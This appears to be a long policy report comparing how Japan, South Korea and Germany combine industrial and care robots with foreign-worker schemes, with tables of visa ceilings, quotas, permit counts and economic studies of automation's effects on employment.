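### What still needs a person

Care workers still do most of the work that involves touching residents, such as washing, dressing and feeding them and taking them to the toilet. They also calm residents who are frightened or confused. Feeding robots have helped some patients eat more independently, and automated baths can reduce a carer's part in washing. But in 2017 only 2.9% of Japanese nursing homes had a machine to help with bathing, and 0.5% had one to help with using the toilet.

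Reluctance explains part of this, as does technology. Nursing staff tend to accept robots for heavy or indirect work but to worry about robots that would bathe, feed or keep company with residents. Similarly, in a survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, Hungarians who look after relatives welcomed help with movement and emergency calls but were more hesitant about feeding and personal care. Residents may feel differently, and some might well prefer a machine to a stranger for help in the bathroom.

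The evidence on what the devices do dates mainly from 2016 to 2022, before engineers began using today's AI models to control robots, so it is of little use for judging how well a newer machine might dress or lift someone. Many prefectures have given a fixed number of subsidies to the homes that applied first. They could test newer machines cheaply by holding a lottery among applicants instead, which would let researchers compare winners with losers a year or two later. The researchers would need to count paid hours of care per resident, including time spent on the machines, as well as falls, sores, resignations and the number of foreign workers each home had hired.

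If staff hours per resident fell in the winning homes without care getting worse, robots would be replacing carers' labor and not just changing their contracts. If those homes also recruited fewer people from abroad, robots would be substituting for migrants. It would be stronger evidence if homes bought lifting or bathing machines without a subsidy and were still using them a year later.

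## Japan's record on robots and foreign workers

Japan has bought robots and hired foreign workers at the same time, and its care homes have often done the same. The number of foreign workers has more than quintupled since 2008, while the number of robots per worker stopped growing in the 1990s. The common account, that Japan kept its borders nearly closed and used machines for work that migrants do elsewhere, is only partly true. Japan did have large numbers of industrial robots well before other countries, and foreigners still make up only about 3.8% of its workers, according to China Daily's *Japan foreign worker record puts migration in focus before vote* (2026).

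### Robots first, migrants later

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, used a survey of Japan's robot makers to trace the country's robot stock back to 1978. The number of robots per 1,000 workers rose rapidly in the 1980s, then held steady or fell through 2017, when the data end. In Germany, South Korea and the United States, the stock rose quickly in the 1990s and 2000s. Adachi and colleagues think Japan's stock declined because old robots wore out and manufacturing shrank, at a time when Japanese firms were investing little in general.

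The timing does not fit the common account well. Japan's working-age population peaked in 1995, so the robot boom came before the workforce began to shrink and ended at about the time the decline started.

The number of foreign workers moved in the opposite direction. Since 2007, employers have had to report the foreigners they hire, and the government counts them at the end of each October. The table lists the totals alongside the main policies. The first count comes from Tokyo's regional immigration bureau, the 2014 figure from Cebu Daily News' *Japan records biggest jump in foreign workers*, and the last two from the labor ministry's statistical tables, *「外国人雇用状況」の届出状況表一覧（令和７年10月末時点）*.

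| Year | Foreign workers | Migration policy | Robots and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 486,398 | Technical intern program, running since 1993 | Robots per worker no longer rising |
| 2014 | 788,000 | Same program | Care-robot subsidies begin the next year |
| 2024 | 2,302,587 | Skilled-worker ceiling raised to 820,000; law passed to replace the intern program | 446 robots per 10,000 factory workers |
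| 2025 | 2,571,037 | New basic policy on admissions | Robot installations fall by 19% |
| 2026 | Not yet published | Ceilings for two schemes total 1,231,900 | Economy ministry sets a "physical AI" goal for 2040 |

Since 2021 the increase has been fastest in jobs that industrial robots don't do.

| Industry | Foreign workers, 2021 | Foreign workers, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 465,729 | 635,075 | +36% |
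| Wholesale and retail | 228,998 | 340,687 | +49% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 203,492 | 319,999 | +57% |
| Construction | 110,018 | 206,468 | +88% |
| Health and welfare | 57,788 | 146,105 | +153% |
| Information and communications | 70,608 | 97,924 | +39% |
| All industries | 1,727,221 | 2,571,037 | +49% |

These figures understate the number of foreigners working in factories, because about 200,000 more work for recruitment and staffing agencies, some of which send people to factories.

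The pandemic offers a rough test of whether employers automate when migrants stop coming. Japan closed its borders to most new workers for much of 2020 to 2022, and the number of technical interns fell from about 402,000 to 343,000. It recovered to 412,501 by October 2023 and reached 499,394 two years later, which suggests that employers had not automated the missing interns' jobs the way California's tomato growers automated the braceros' jobs. But employers probably expected the borders to reopen, and many had fewer customers during the closure, so this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent one.

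### From interns to skilled workers

For decades the government's stated policy was to welcome foreign professionals and to be cautious about everyone else. In practice, it let in many manual workers under other categories. In 2025 about a quarter of foreign workers were permanent residents, spouses of Japanese citizens, or others whose status was based on family ties or long residence. Another 17% were mostly students with part-time jobs. Students make up 38% of foreign workers in hotels and restaurants.

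The technical intern program, which began in 1993, was the main route for foreign manual workers. Interns come for up to five years, officially to learn skills to take back to developing countries. The law states that the program is not a means of securing labor. Yet more than two thirds of interns work in factories or on building sites, and the program does not cap their numbers by sector. Interns generally cannot change employers.

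The Specified Skilled Worker visa, created in April 2019, was Japan's first scheme to openly admit workers for manual jobs. Applicants must pass tests of skill and Japanese, though former interns can largely skip them. Type 1 lasts up to five years, and type 2 requires more advanced skills. The visa had 284,466 holders by December 2024, and 404,527 people held type 1 alone by the end of March 2026. The labor ministry's count is lower because employers do not have to report interns who change to the new visa and stay in the same job.

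In April 2027 the Employment for Skill Development system will begin to replace the intern program. Japan's economy ministry describes the new system's purpose as training and securing workers, so the law will no longer present these jobs as foreign aid. Workers will stay for three years, or up to four if they fail the final test, and should then qualify for the Specified Skilled Worker visa. Together the two schemes allow about eight years in Japan.

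The new system also lets workers change employers within the same kind of work if they pass basic tests of skill and Japanese. They must wait one year in some sectors and two in others, including care, construction, restaurants and most manufacturing. An intern who can't leave has little power to ask for higher pay, which makes labor cheap compared with a machine. If workers can move, employers may have to pay more to keep them, which could make some machines worth buying. The two-year wait will delay this effect in the sectors that employ the most interns.

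### How the government calculates its ceilings

Japan's official method subtracts expected productivity gains before it counts migrants. The basic policy behind both schemes allows foreign workers only where a serious shortage remains after employers have tried to raise productivity and recruit in Japan. The Justice Ministry, which runs the immigration system, publishes the calculation for each of 19 sectors up to March 2029:

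foreign workers = (workers needed − workers available) − productivity gains − extra recruitment in Japan

Care shows how this works. Local plans for long-term care insurance imply a need for 2,357,300 care workers in the year to March 2029. The ministry assumes that the existing workforce, excluding Specified Skilled Workers, will stay at its 2023 level of 2,098,000, which leaves a shortage of 259,300. It expects robots and software to make care about 2% more efficient, which is worth 47,100 workers. It also expects about 10,000 more people a year to enter care from within Japan, or 51,500 in all. The remainder is the ceiling:

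259,300 − 47,100 − 51,500 = 160,700

The government divides this ceiling of 160,700 foreign carers into 126,900 Specified Skilled Workers and 33,800 people in the new training system. The ceiling assumes that care homes become 2% more efficient, a modest gain close to the 3% saving from bed sensors in the previous section's hypothetical home. Each additional percentage point would lower the ceiling by about 23,600, so Japan would plan for 113,600 foreign carers at 4% and none at about 8.8%. If care homes saved no labor, they would be short of 47,100 workers even after filling every foreign post.

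| Sector | Expected shortage | Productivity gains | Recruitment in Japan | Foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 683,700 | 330,900 | 33,600 | 319,200 |
| Agriculture | 389,000 | 209,400 | 80,000 | 99,600 |
| Construction | 360,000 | 149,000 | 11,500 | 199,500 |
| Food and drink manufacturing | 288,400 | 38,200 | 55,300 | 194,900 |
| Road transport | 287,900 | 142,800 | 123,000 | 22,100 |
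| Care | 259,300 | 47,100 | 51,500 | 160,700 |
| Restaurants | 256,000 | 157,700 | 43,000 | 55,300 |
| All 19 sectors | 3,099,500 | 1,328,300 | 539,300 | 1,231,900 |

Across all sectors, the government expects productivity gains to cover 43% of the shortage and foreign workers to cover 40%. Some of these gains would come without robots. In farming, officials expect the average worker to manage 0.6 hectares more than the current average of about 3, as farms grow larger. In trucking, they estimate that drivers will work 35.5 million hours beyond the legal limit, and they plan to remove 90% of these hours through better logistics, without driverless trucks. At 250 hours per driver, that is the equivalent of 127,800 drivers.

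Nobody yet knows whether employers will achieve these planned gains. Members of the government's expert panel asked it to compare the assumed gains with actual results and to avoid unrealistic targets. The government has promised to examine the results when it sets the ceilings that start in April 2029.

A second weakness is that the formula takes little account of pay. It estimates how many workers each sector needs from care plans, tourism targets or economic growth, regardless of the wages employers offer. The number needed in factories, for example, grows by 1.3% a year in line with forecast GDP. The formula includes higher wages only as a way to recruit more people in Japan. If some employers would hire fewer workers rather than pay more, it overstates the labor shortage in the economic sense.

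The formula also treats productivity gains and migration as independent, but the German and Danish studies suggest they are not. A ceiling high enough to fill the shortage may therefore make the productivity target harder to reach.

### Whether the ceilings limit anyone

Japan first capped the number of Specified Skilled Workers at 345,150 for the five years from April 2019. In March 2024 the government raised the cap to 820,000 for the next five years, and in January 2026 it lowered it to 805,700. Officials said that sectors could manage with fewer workers by raising productivity, including through digital technology, according to The Tribune's *Japan to overhaul foreign labor system with new 426000 worker cap*.

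The cut was deeper in most sectors than in the total. Manufacturers of industrial products gained 26,200 places, and three new sectors (linen supply, warehousing and recycling) received 16,600. The combined ceiling for all other sectors fell by 57,100, or about 9%. Shipbuilding and hotels each lost about a third of their places.

Few employers will notice the ceiling on Specified Skilled Workers soon, because only half the places were filled at the end of March 2026. The ceiling for the new training system is 426,200, slightly below the 449,432 interns in Japan in June 2025. Together, the two ceilings allow about 450,000 more people than the two existing schemes had in June 2025, an increase of 57%.

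Restaurants are the exception, having filled 95.4% of their visa places by March 2026, which left room for about 2,300 more people. If the government keeps the ceiling where it is, economists could use it as a natural experiment, comparing purchases of ordering tablets, dishwashing machines and serving robots by restaurants that relied on the visa with those by restaurants that employed mainly students.

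Ichikawa, a member of the expert panel, calculated that if every current intern in industrial products moved to the Specified Skilled Worker visa, the sector would have 188,000 holders, close to its limit of 199,500. If the sector reached the limit, workers Japan had spent years training might have to go home. The Justice Ministry (法務省) replied that it could change how places are divided between the two schemes.

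### What cheaper robots did to factory jobs

The official formula assumes that a productivity gain equal to one worker's output reduces the need for workers by one. Japan's experience with factory robots casts doubt on this. Adachi and colleagues studied how employment changed between 1978 and 2017 as robots became cheaper. They used a Japanese survey that recorded the number and value of robots sold for each type of work, such as welding or assembly, whereas most studies have data on the number of robots but not their prices.

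Industries use very different mixes of robots. In 1982 makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46% of their robot budgets on welding robots, while makers of electrical machinery spent 3%. If the price of welding robots fell by 10% and other prices stayed the same, the average price of a robot would fall by about 4.6% for the transport firms and 0.3% for the electrical firms. Adachi and colleagues compared industries where robot prices fell a lot with those where they did not.

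Adachi and colleagues found that a 1% fall in an industry's robot price raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. At those rates, a price fall that led carmakers to use about 7% more robots would also lead them to employ about 2% more workers. Output also rose when robot prices fell, so the extra output from cheaper production seems to have created more work than the robots took over.

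The results held when Adachi and colleagues used export prices, left out each industry's own purchases, or dropped the car and electrical industries. These checks address the concern that a boom in car sales could change the price of robots, so that prices would respond to jobs rather than jobs to prices. The 2024 version of the paper, in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reaches the same conclusion.

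Their estimate for local areas is harder to take literally. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 2.2% more employment, or about 22 jobs per robot, mostly in manufacturing. The comparable American estimate, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, is a loss of 1.6%. A single robot can hardly create 22 jobs, so the Japanese estimate may partly reflect other changes in areas with growing export industries.

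Japan may also be a special case. It adopted robots unusually early and makes them itself, according to a column from RIETI, a Japanese government research institute. The firms in the study were mostly using a new technology to compete for growing markets. A food factory that buys a packing robot in 2026, in a country with fewer customers every year, has less reason to expect higher sales.

None of this evidence measures migration directly. But if robots make factories grow, they can also increase demand for foreign workers. *Robots and Employment* makes it plausible that robots and migrants were complements in Japan's car industry, even where they competed for individual tasks.

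Testing this properly would require records of which firms bought robots and which hired foreigners, like those Mann and Pozzoli used for Denmark. Japanese research has come closer to addressing how robots affect jobs in general. *Robotics Technology and Firm-level Employment Adjustment in Japan* (2020), for instance, tracked job creation and loss in divisions of manufacturing firms, but it used robot figures for whole industries and did not examine who held the jobs.

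### What the government decided in 2025 and 2026

The Cabinet adopted the basic policy for both schemes on 11 March 2025 and the detailed rules for each sector on 23 January 2026. The basic policy requires officials to consider labor shortages as well as the effects of admissions on the labor market, public safety and relations with the workers' home countries.

Between those decisions, the government began to reconsider the whole system. In October 2025 the Immigration Services Agency argued that Japan should prepare for foreigners to become more than 10% of the population, up from about 2.8% then. It noted that the government had never properly discussed how to manage total numbers. The two schemes for manual sectors have ceilings, but there are generally none for professionals, students or family members. By the end of 2025 the country had 4.13 million foreign residents, or 3.35% of the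 population. Immigration was also an issue in the February 2026 election.

The economy ministry's goal for physical AI is a share of world sales, and it does not include an estimate of how many migrants Japan could do without. The robots are meant for places such as warehouses, factories and data centers. Gioino reports that Japan is investing $6.3 billion in robotics under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, and that labor shortages were the main reason Japanese firms were adopting automation and AI, according to a 2024 survey.

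The government is therefore supporting both automation and foreign labor. The two policies are linked mainly through the formula for hiring ceilings, in which officials' assumptions about productivity determine how many foreigners a sector may hire. They assume gains of 2% for care and about 1% a year for construction, so they do not seem to expect AI-driven robots to transform either sector before 2029.

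### Substitution, sector by sector

Factories fit the common account best. In 2017, the electrical machinery and transport equipment industries bought 68% of the robots sold in Japan. They now employ roughly a quarter of the foreigners in manufacturing, although the industry categories don't match exactly. Food factories employ a third of these foreign workers, about 204,000 people. Food is soft, irregular and cheap, so robots handle it less easily than car parts. Migrants appear to be concentrated where robots are less useful, as the task model predicts.

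But carmakers and other producers of transport equipment still employ 106,000 foreigners, more than any other branch of manufacturing the labor ministry lists except food. These counts are not adjusted for industry size. Robots may have limited the number of foreigners in car plants, but they have not removed the need for them.

Japan's construction industry has relied on foreign workers rather than robots. Their number nearly doubled in four years, and interns make up 58% of them. The ceiling of 199,500 foreign workers is larger than the labor savings that officials expect from productivity gains, even though that estimate assumes steady improvement every year.

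While Japan has subsidized care robots, foreign employment in health and welfare has grown faster than in any other large sector. The evidence suggests that the sector is using both, with little sign so far that robots are replacing foreign carers.

Restaurants and farms fall between these cases. Officials expect most of the labor savings in both to come from productivity, but nearly all the restaurant places are already filled, which suggests that hiring has moved faster than automation. Farming's expected savings depend heavily on older farmers leaving and others taking over their land, which would reduce the demand for workers even without robots.

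The data on road transport don't yet support any conclusion. Only 333 people held the visa in March 2026, against 22,100 places, but the sector joined the scheme in 2024 and requires a Japanese driving license. Bus and taxi drivers also generally need better Japanese.

AI software could most easily replace foreign workers in office jobs, which the ceiling formula does not cover. In October 2025 Japan had 468,068 people on its main visa for engineers, specialists and international business staff, 13.8% more than a year earlier. The number of foreigners working in information and communications rose by 8.1%. If AI were already displacing foreign professionals in Japan, these figures should have fallen first, although they could have grown faster without AI.

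## South Korea's record on robots and guest workers

South Korea has the world's highest robot density and also admits tens of thousands of manual workers from poorer Asian countries every year. Most of the robots work in large electronics and car plants, while most of the guest workers are in small factories and on farms. This division exists partly because the law generally bars large companies from using the main guest-worker scheme.

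### How the Employment Permit System works

The Employment Permit System (EPS), which began in 2004, lets employers hire workers from 16 Asian countries on E-9 visas. It covers manufacturing, farming, fishing, construction and some services. With a few exceptions, only firms with fewer than 300 employees qualify, and an employer must first spend at least seven days trying to hire Koreans (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea opens final 2026 round of foreign worker permits*). A worker can stay for three years, plus another year and ten months if the employer rehires them (Jung, 2026, *Korean companies want migrant workers to stay longer, but also fear job-switching*). The rules also restrict workers from changing employers.

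The number of guest workers a firm can hire depends on how many Koreans it employs. In 2019, a manufacturer with one to five Korean workers could hire up to five guest workers, and one with 201 to 300 could hire up to 30, according to Lee, Peri and Yang (2026) in *The Effects of a Sudden Stop in Low-Skilled Immigration*. Guest workers could therefore make up half the workforce at a manufacturer with five Koreans, but only about 9% at one with 300.

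A government committee also sets a national quota each year. For 2026 it considered labor market trends in each industry, employer surveys and ministry requests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *80,000 Foreign Workers to Be Introduced Next Year* (2025). It allotted 50,000 places to manufacturing, 10,000 to farming, 7,000 to fishing, 2,000 to construction and 1,000 to services, and kept 10,000 in reserve for any sector. Japan's formula subtracts expected productivity gains, but Korean officials did not list them among the factors they considered.

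### Why the quota rose and fell

The figures in the table come from The Korea Times' *Number of foreign workers under Employment Permit System hits record high* (2026).

| Year | Quota for new workers | EPS workers in the country |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not given | 159,463 |
| 2022 | 69,000 | 203,121 |
| 2023 | 120,000 | 247,191 |
| 2024 | 165,000 | 271,925 |
| 2025 | 130,000 | 282,839 |
| 2026 | 80,000 | 287,424 (July) |

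The government raised the quota because employers were struggling to find workers after the pandemic. In August 2023 it also announced that it would double the number of foreigners each factory or farm could hire, and it opened the scheme to parcel loading and some larger provincial manufacturers, as The Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Worker Quota Set at 120,000 Next Year* reported. The government said it cut the quota for 2026 because employers had largely met their post-pandemic need for workers and vacancies in manufacturing and construction had clearly fallen. It did not cite automation as a reason for either change.

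The cut mostly removed places that employers were not using. Employers had obtained only 48,668 permits by the end of November 2025, or 37% of that year's quota, according to the Nepali news site myRepublica. By July 2026 they had applied for 38,998 and received 31,986, or 40% of the new, smaller quota, according to Herald Economy's *고용허가제 외국인 28.7만명 역대 최대…서비스업은 10명 중 4명만 고용허가* (2026). Construction firms had applied for only a third of their 2,000 places during a building slump. The total number of EPS workers still rose because more people arrived than left.

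Employers have not filled the quota, so the recent cuts to it cannot have made labor much scarcer and are unlikely to have pushed many firms toward machines. Individual employers can still fail to get workers because they offer substandard housing, their workplace does not qualify or their paperwork is still being processed. Service firms received only 59% of the permits they applied for, compared with 82% for all industries.

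### State support for robots and AI

The government supports automation far more than one would expect from its migration policy. By the end of 2022 it had helped firms, mostly small ones, set up about 30,000 smart factories, which use sensors and software to monitor or run production, though most of these were at a basic level. In early 2024 it set a goal of a million robots in use by 2030, with more than 3 trillion won (roughly $2 billion) of public and private investment. In 2025 it formed an alliance of robot makers and universities to develop humanoid robots, and its 2026 budget set aside about 10 trillion won for AI, roughly three times the 2025 amount.

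In 2018 South Korea cut the tax credit that large firms received for investing in automation from 7% to 3%. Korean industries then installed 28% fewer robots on average than the same industries in Japan, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes robot taxes. Some firms with plenty of cash hired more people instead, but the average effect on employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

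The 28% fall seems too large to be the effect of the cut alone, which raised the after-tax cost of a 100-million-won robot from 93 million to 97 million won, or about 4%. Part of the fall may reflect other differences between the two countries, such as the timing of investment by Korea's electronics companies. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and it suggests that large Korean firms weigh the price of a robot against the cost of workers, as the task model assumes.

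### Why small factories hire instead

Jeong and Jo found from company data that robots and AI are mostly used in large electronics and car firms (*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*). Hyundai Motor's interest in humanoid robots has prompted a debate about jobs in South Korea. In a commentary, ITIF (2026) argues that slowing automation would not save Korean jobs in the long run, because firms would invest in countries where they could raise productivity faster.

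In a survey of 503 small manufacturers, 93.8% said they hired foreigners because it was hard to recruit Koreans, and only 2.6% said they did so to save money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *98.2% of SMEs Plan to Maintain or Increase Foreign Worker Employment*. Similarly, evidence that Lee and colleagues collected in 2019 shows that manufacturers in the scheme had filled only 69% of the machine-operator jobs they had planned to give to Koreans, mostly because nobody applied. But these firms paid an average of 2.5 million won a month, about a quarter less than the manufacturing average of 3.4 million, so at least some of the shortage is of Koreans willing to work for that pay.

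Foreign workers' jobs look suitable for machines. The Ministry of Justice's *2025 외국인 고용 실태조사*, a survey of manufacturers with fewer than 300 staff, found that 81.1% of their foreign workers mainly did simple, repetitive work, compared with 28.1% of their Korean workers.

Scale probably explains why so many of these firms keep hiring guest workers. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot costs 24 million won a year to own, however much it is used. It would cost 6,000 won an hour in a large plant that runs it for 4,000 hours, but 24,000 won an hour in a workshop with only 1,000 hours of suitable work. The average guest worker earned 2.26 million won a month in 2019, or roughly 11,000 won an hour, so the large plant would save money by buying the robot and the workshop by hiring the worker. Two fifths of the manufacturers that Lee and colleagues surveyed had fewer than ten workers.

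Shipyards do not fully fit the contrast between exporters and small firms. They are exporters, yet they needed a special guest-worker quota from April 2023 until the end of 2025. Subcontractors do much of the work in the yards, and many are small enough to use the EPS. Since January 2026 the yards have had to draw on the general manufacturing quota. The government says this will not cause difficulties, but it has set up a task force to watch for them.

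The EPS figures understate how much farms depend on migrants. A separate scheme for seasonal workers has 109,000 places in 2026, more than the whole EPS quota, according to BAL's *2026 quota set for nonprofessional foreign workers* (2025). In July the government added nearly 17,000 seasonal workers for farms and fisheries.

### What firms did when guest workers stopped coming

Lee and colleagues used the pandemic as a natural experiment. South Korea issued almost no new EPS visas for most of 2020 and 2021, and the number of EPS workers fell from 276,000 in 2019 to 217,000 in 2021. (These figures are from immigration records, which show a higher total for 2021 than the labor ministry's count in the table.) If Korean manufacturers could easily replace guest workers with machines, those that relied most on guest workers should have automated.

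A manufacturer that employs many migrants may already be struggling, so comparing firms directly would be misleading. The study therefore used the official ceilings to calculate the largest share of foreign workers each firm could have. A factory with ten Koreans could hire seven guest workers, or 41% of its staff, while one with eleven could hire ten, or 48%. The two factories are almost the same size, so the difference in their dependence on migrants comes mainly from the rule.

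Firms permitted a higher share of guest workers were more likely to close. Of 761 manufacturers, 33 (4.3%) shut down within a year. A permitted share 10 percentage points higher raised the chance of closing by about 1.2 percentage points, and the effect was strongest among the firms that paid the least. The effect was similar when Lee and colleagues excluded exporters, which the pandemic had hit in other ways, but the estimate rests on few closures.

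Only 1.9% of the surviving firms named automation as their main response to the shortage, and firms that lost more guest workers were not clearly more likely to do so. Nor did they hire noticeably more new Koreans. They kept their existing Korean staff longer and apparently moved some of them to simpler tasks, and those workers' pay fell. Many firms wanted more guest workers. Migrants and Koreans seem to have been complements in these factories, since the Koreans became less productive without the migrants.

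This is stronger evidence than Japan's experience in the same period, but it covers only one year. The second survey took place in January 2021, when employers could still expect the border to reopen. A firm that bought one machine but mainly coped in other ways would not count as automating. For a firm that lost guest workers equal to a tenth of its staff, the estimates are compatible with anything from a 3-percentage-point fall to a 6-point rise in the chance of choosing automation, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

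Ahn (2026), in *Low-skilled immigration and automation*, found by contrast that Korean firms were less likely to adopt new automation where low-skilled migrants were easier to find. Ahn followed workplaces over time and used each region's share of overseas Koreans (people of Korean descent from other countries) as an instrument for the supply of these migrants. The effect was strongest in workplaces that did repetitive work, already had more automation or employed mostly permanent staff.

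The two findings are compatible if a firm needs some experience with machines before it can respond to a labor shortage by buying more. A factory with an automated line can extend it, but a nine-person workshop has nobody to install or maintain a first robot. One weakness of Ahn's instrument is that overseas Koreans may have settled near industries that have always relied on manual labor and might have automated slowly anyway.

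An older study, 남성일, 전재식 and 김진웅 (2015), tracked small and medium-sized manufacturers from 2005 to 2010. When an industry's share of foreign workers rose, its share of total employment also rose, but its share of sales did not. The scheme may therefore have kept some labor-intensive industries larger than they would otherwise have been.

### Shops without staff and homes with foreign carers

Services employ only 1,410 EPS workers, or 0.5% of the total, and some service owners have removed their staff. Unstaffed cafes, noodle shops, flower shops and clothing boutiques have spread across the country, according to the South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026). The fire agency estimated that there were 9,000 by the end of 2024, and the payments company Samsung Card estimates that the number roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Owners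 say that they cannot find suitable staff and that wages are rising.

The chain Lounge X uses robot arms to make coffee in eight unstaffed cafes. In many other unstaffed shops, customers serve themselves and pay at a machine. This model depends on low rates of petty crime, so it may not transfer to countries with more shoplifting. The owners plausibly automated because they had little access to guest workers, but nobody has yet tested whether a larger guest-worker quota for services would have slowed the spread of these shops.

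Home care has no such substitute, and the dispute there is about pay. In September 2024 the Seoul city government and the labor ministry began a pilot in which 100 women from the Philippines did childcare and housework on E-9 visas. They earned the Korean minimum wage, and full-time help cost a family about 2.4 million won a month, which few young parents could afford.

In March 2024 the Bank of Korea proposed two ways to make foreign carers cheaper. Households could hire them directly, which would put them outside the minimum-wage law, or the government could admit carers through the Employment Permit System (EPS) and set a lower minimum wage for the whole care sector. Labor unions and migrant groups objected that paying people less because they are foreign is discrimination, and that cheaper foreign carers would lower the pay of Korean carers, many of whom are older women.

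Pritchett's argument supports the bank's position, since a Filipino carer could earn less than the Korean minimum and still much more than at home. But the objection about Korean carers' pay is also sound, because a lower minimum for the whole sector would apply to them too. The government adopted neither proposal for the pilot, and in December 2025 it decided not to make the pilot permanent. The workers already in the country can stay for as long as other E-9 workers can. Care still has a labor shortage, and Japan's experience gives little reason to expect robots to fill it.

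### Do robots and migrants serve the same employers?

The companies that use robots mostly do not employ guest workers, but this does not show that robots have replaced migrants. A carmaker with 5,000 employees cannot hire through the Employment Permit System (EPS), so it may have automated partly because it had no access to guest workers. Its robots may also increase demand for migrants, as robots may have done in Japan's car industry, but in South Korea the extra jobs would be at the carmaker's small suppliers.

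Economists could use the 300-employee limit to test this by comparing the robot purchases of manufacturers with 280 employees, which can hire guest workers, with those of manufacturers with 320, which generally cannot. Other benefits for small firms also end at that size, though, and some owners may stay below the limit to keep them.

More workplaces may combine guest workers with automation if the workers stay longer. Employers have little reason to train someone who must leave within five years, and The Asia Business Daily's *Skilled Talent Development Remains Out of Reach* describes short stays and simple tasks as an obstacle to smart factories in small firms. In the Korea Enterprises Federation survey that Jung reports, 49.4% of 310 employers said the short stay was their biggest difficulty with the guest worker system, up from 31.4% in 2023. In May 2026 the government began full discussions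 on longer stays and better training, according to Naeil Shinmun's *Ministry of Employment Revises Foreign Worker System* (2026).

It is also considering looser limits on changing employers, which firms like much less. Half of the firms surveyed worried that departures would disrupt production. More than a quarter had received a transfer request in the past year, most often because a worker was unhappy with pay or conditions. As in Japan, freer movement could push up pay and so encourage some small manufacturers to automate.

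## Germany's record on automation and skilled immigration

Germany has automated its factories and admitted large numbers of migrants over the same decades. Its robot density is slightly higher than Japan's. Foreign nationals accounted for most of Germany's employment growth between 2014 and 2025, and people from outside the EU alone accounted for 43% of that growth, according to dpa's *Foreign nationals stabilise German labour market* (2026). A country can therefore do both, though the patent study of ethnic German arrivals suggests that Germany might have had even more robots without immigration.

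### Who paid for the robots

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses German social insurance records to study how robots affected workers between 1994 and 2014. It estimates each region's exposure to robots from the region's original mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationwide. For example, if a fifth of a region's workers made cars and carmakers added 100 robots per 1,000 workers, the region's exposure from cars alone would be 20 robots per 1,000 workers (these numbers are hypothetical). As an instrument, the study uses the same industries' robot purchases in other rich countries, much as the Norwegian study did.

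An earlier version of the study, *German Robots* (2017), estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, for a total of roughly 275,000, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period. But the regions with more robots also gained enough service jobs to offset the whole loss.

Few people already working in the factories lost their jobs to robots. Those more exposed to robots were more likely to stay with their employer than similar workers who were less exposed, often because they moved to new tasks in the same plant. Manufacturers cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people, and more young people chose university over vocational training. The 2017 version also found that robots lowered the earnings of machine operators with mid-level qualifications and raised those of managers.

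The German result is milder than the Norwegian one, in which men facing both robots and migrants lost the most. Growth in services probably helped. But the German study did not examine migrants separately, and newly arrived migrants have no factory jobs to keep. Fewer openings in manufacturing presumably pushed more of them toward services, much as they did school leavers.

### How the immigration law works

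EU citizens can work in Germany without a permit. For everyone else, the main law is the Skilled Immigration Act, which took effect in March 2020. It opened all skilled occupations to people with vocational training, whereas the previous rules had favored graduates and occupations on a shortage list. Applicants generally needed a job offer and confirmation from a German authority that their qualification matched a German one.

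Confirming foreign qualifications is slow, and much of the 2023 reform aimed to get around it. The reform took effect in stages between November 2023 and June 2024, and made these main changes:

- It lowered the minimum salary for the EU Blue Card, a residence permit for graduates, and opened the card to more IT specialists and recent graduates.
- It let some people with at least two years of relevant experience take a job without having their qualification recognized in Germany.
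- It created a "recognition partnership", in which people start work and complete the recognition process after they arrive.
- It let skilled workers apply for permanent residence after three years instead of four.

The reform also introduced the Opportunity Card, which lets people come for up to a year to look for work. People whose qualification Germany fully recognizes are eligible directly. According to the employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW, 2025), others need a vocational qualification or degree that their home country recognizes, some German or good English, enough money to live on, and six points for such things as age, experience and language. For example, a 32-year-old electrician would reach six with two points for being under 35, two for two years of recent experience and two for intermediate German.

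### Admissions by route

The table shows how many people received each kind of residence permit for the first time. The figures come from *Vergabe von Aufenthaltstiteln im Rahmen der Anwerbung ausländischer Arbeitskräfte* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question. The graduate row combines the Blue Card with the ordinary permit for graduates because the Blue Card only got its own category in November 2023.

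| Route | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, including the Blue Card | 71,894 | 70,842 | 84,202 |
| Vocational training in Germany | 20,479 | 29,782 | 43,417 |
| Workers with vocational qualifications | 16,737 | 25,278 | 35,260 |
| Recognition of a foreign qualification | 8,023 | 8,290 | 11,070 |
| Researchers | 6,104 | 6,424 | 8,903 |
| Opportunity Card | not yet available | 1,659 | 4,045 |

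Permits for vocational training more than doubled in two years. Vietnamese, Moroccan and Indian citizens received the most. The increase may partly reflect the change that Dauth and colleagues found, with foreign trainees filling places that young Germans no longer want, but smaller German birth cohorts are probably the bigger reason.

The figures do not show how many people arrived in a given year. Entry visas have usually been valid for twelve months since the summer of 2023, so a worker who came in 2024 may not appear until 2025. The table also leaves out the Western Balkans rule, a large route for workers from six countries. The Federal Employment Agency's approvals for foreigners to take jobs are a broader measure. They rose 17% in 2025 to about 521,000, and three quarters were for labor migration, according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *Schnellere Arbeitsmarktzulassungen für Fachkräfte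 aus dem Ausland geglückt*.

Germany sets no overall target for skilled immigration, but the 2023 bill mentioned 30,000 Opportunity Cards a year. DeZIM-Institut, a migration research institute, considers this only a guide and thinks it was unrealistic to expect so many at the start. Visas are the best measure of the card's use because most cardholders switch straight from the visa to a work permit. German missions abroad issued 10,888 of these visas in the first twelve months and 13,594 in the year to November 2025, or 45% of the guide figure. The monthly number has been roughly flat since early 2025, so the card does not seem on course to reach 30,000.

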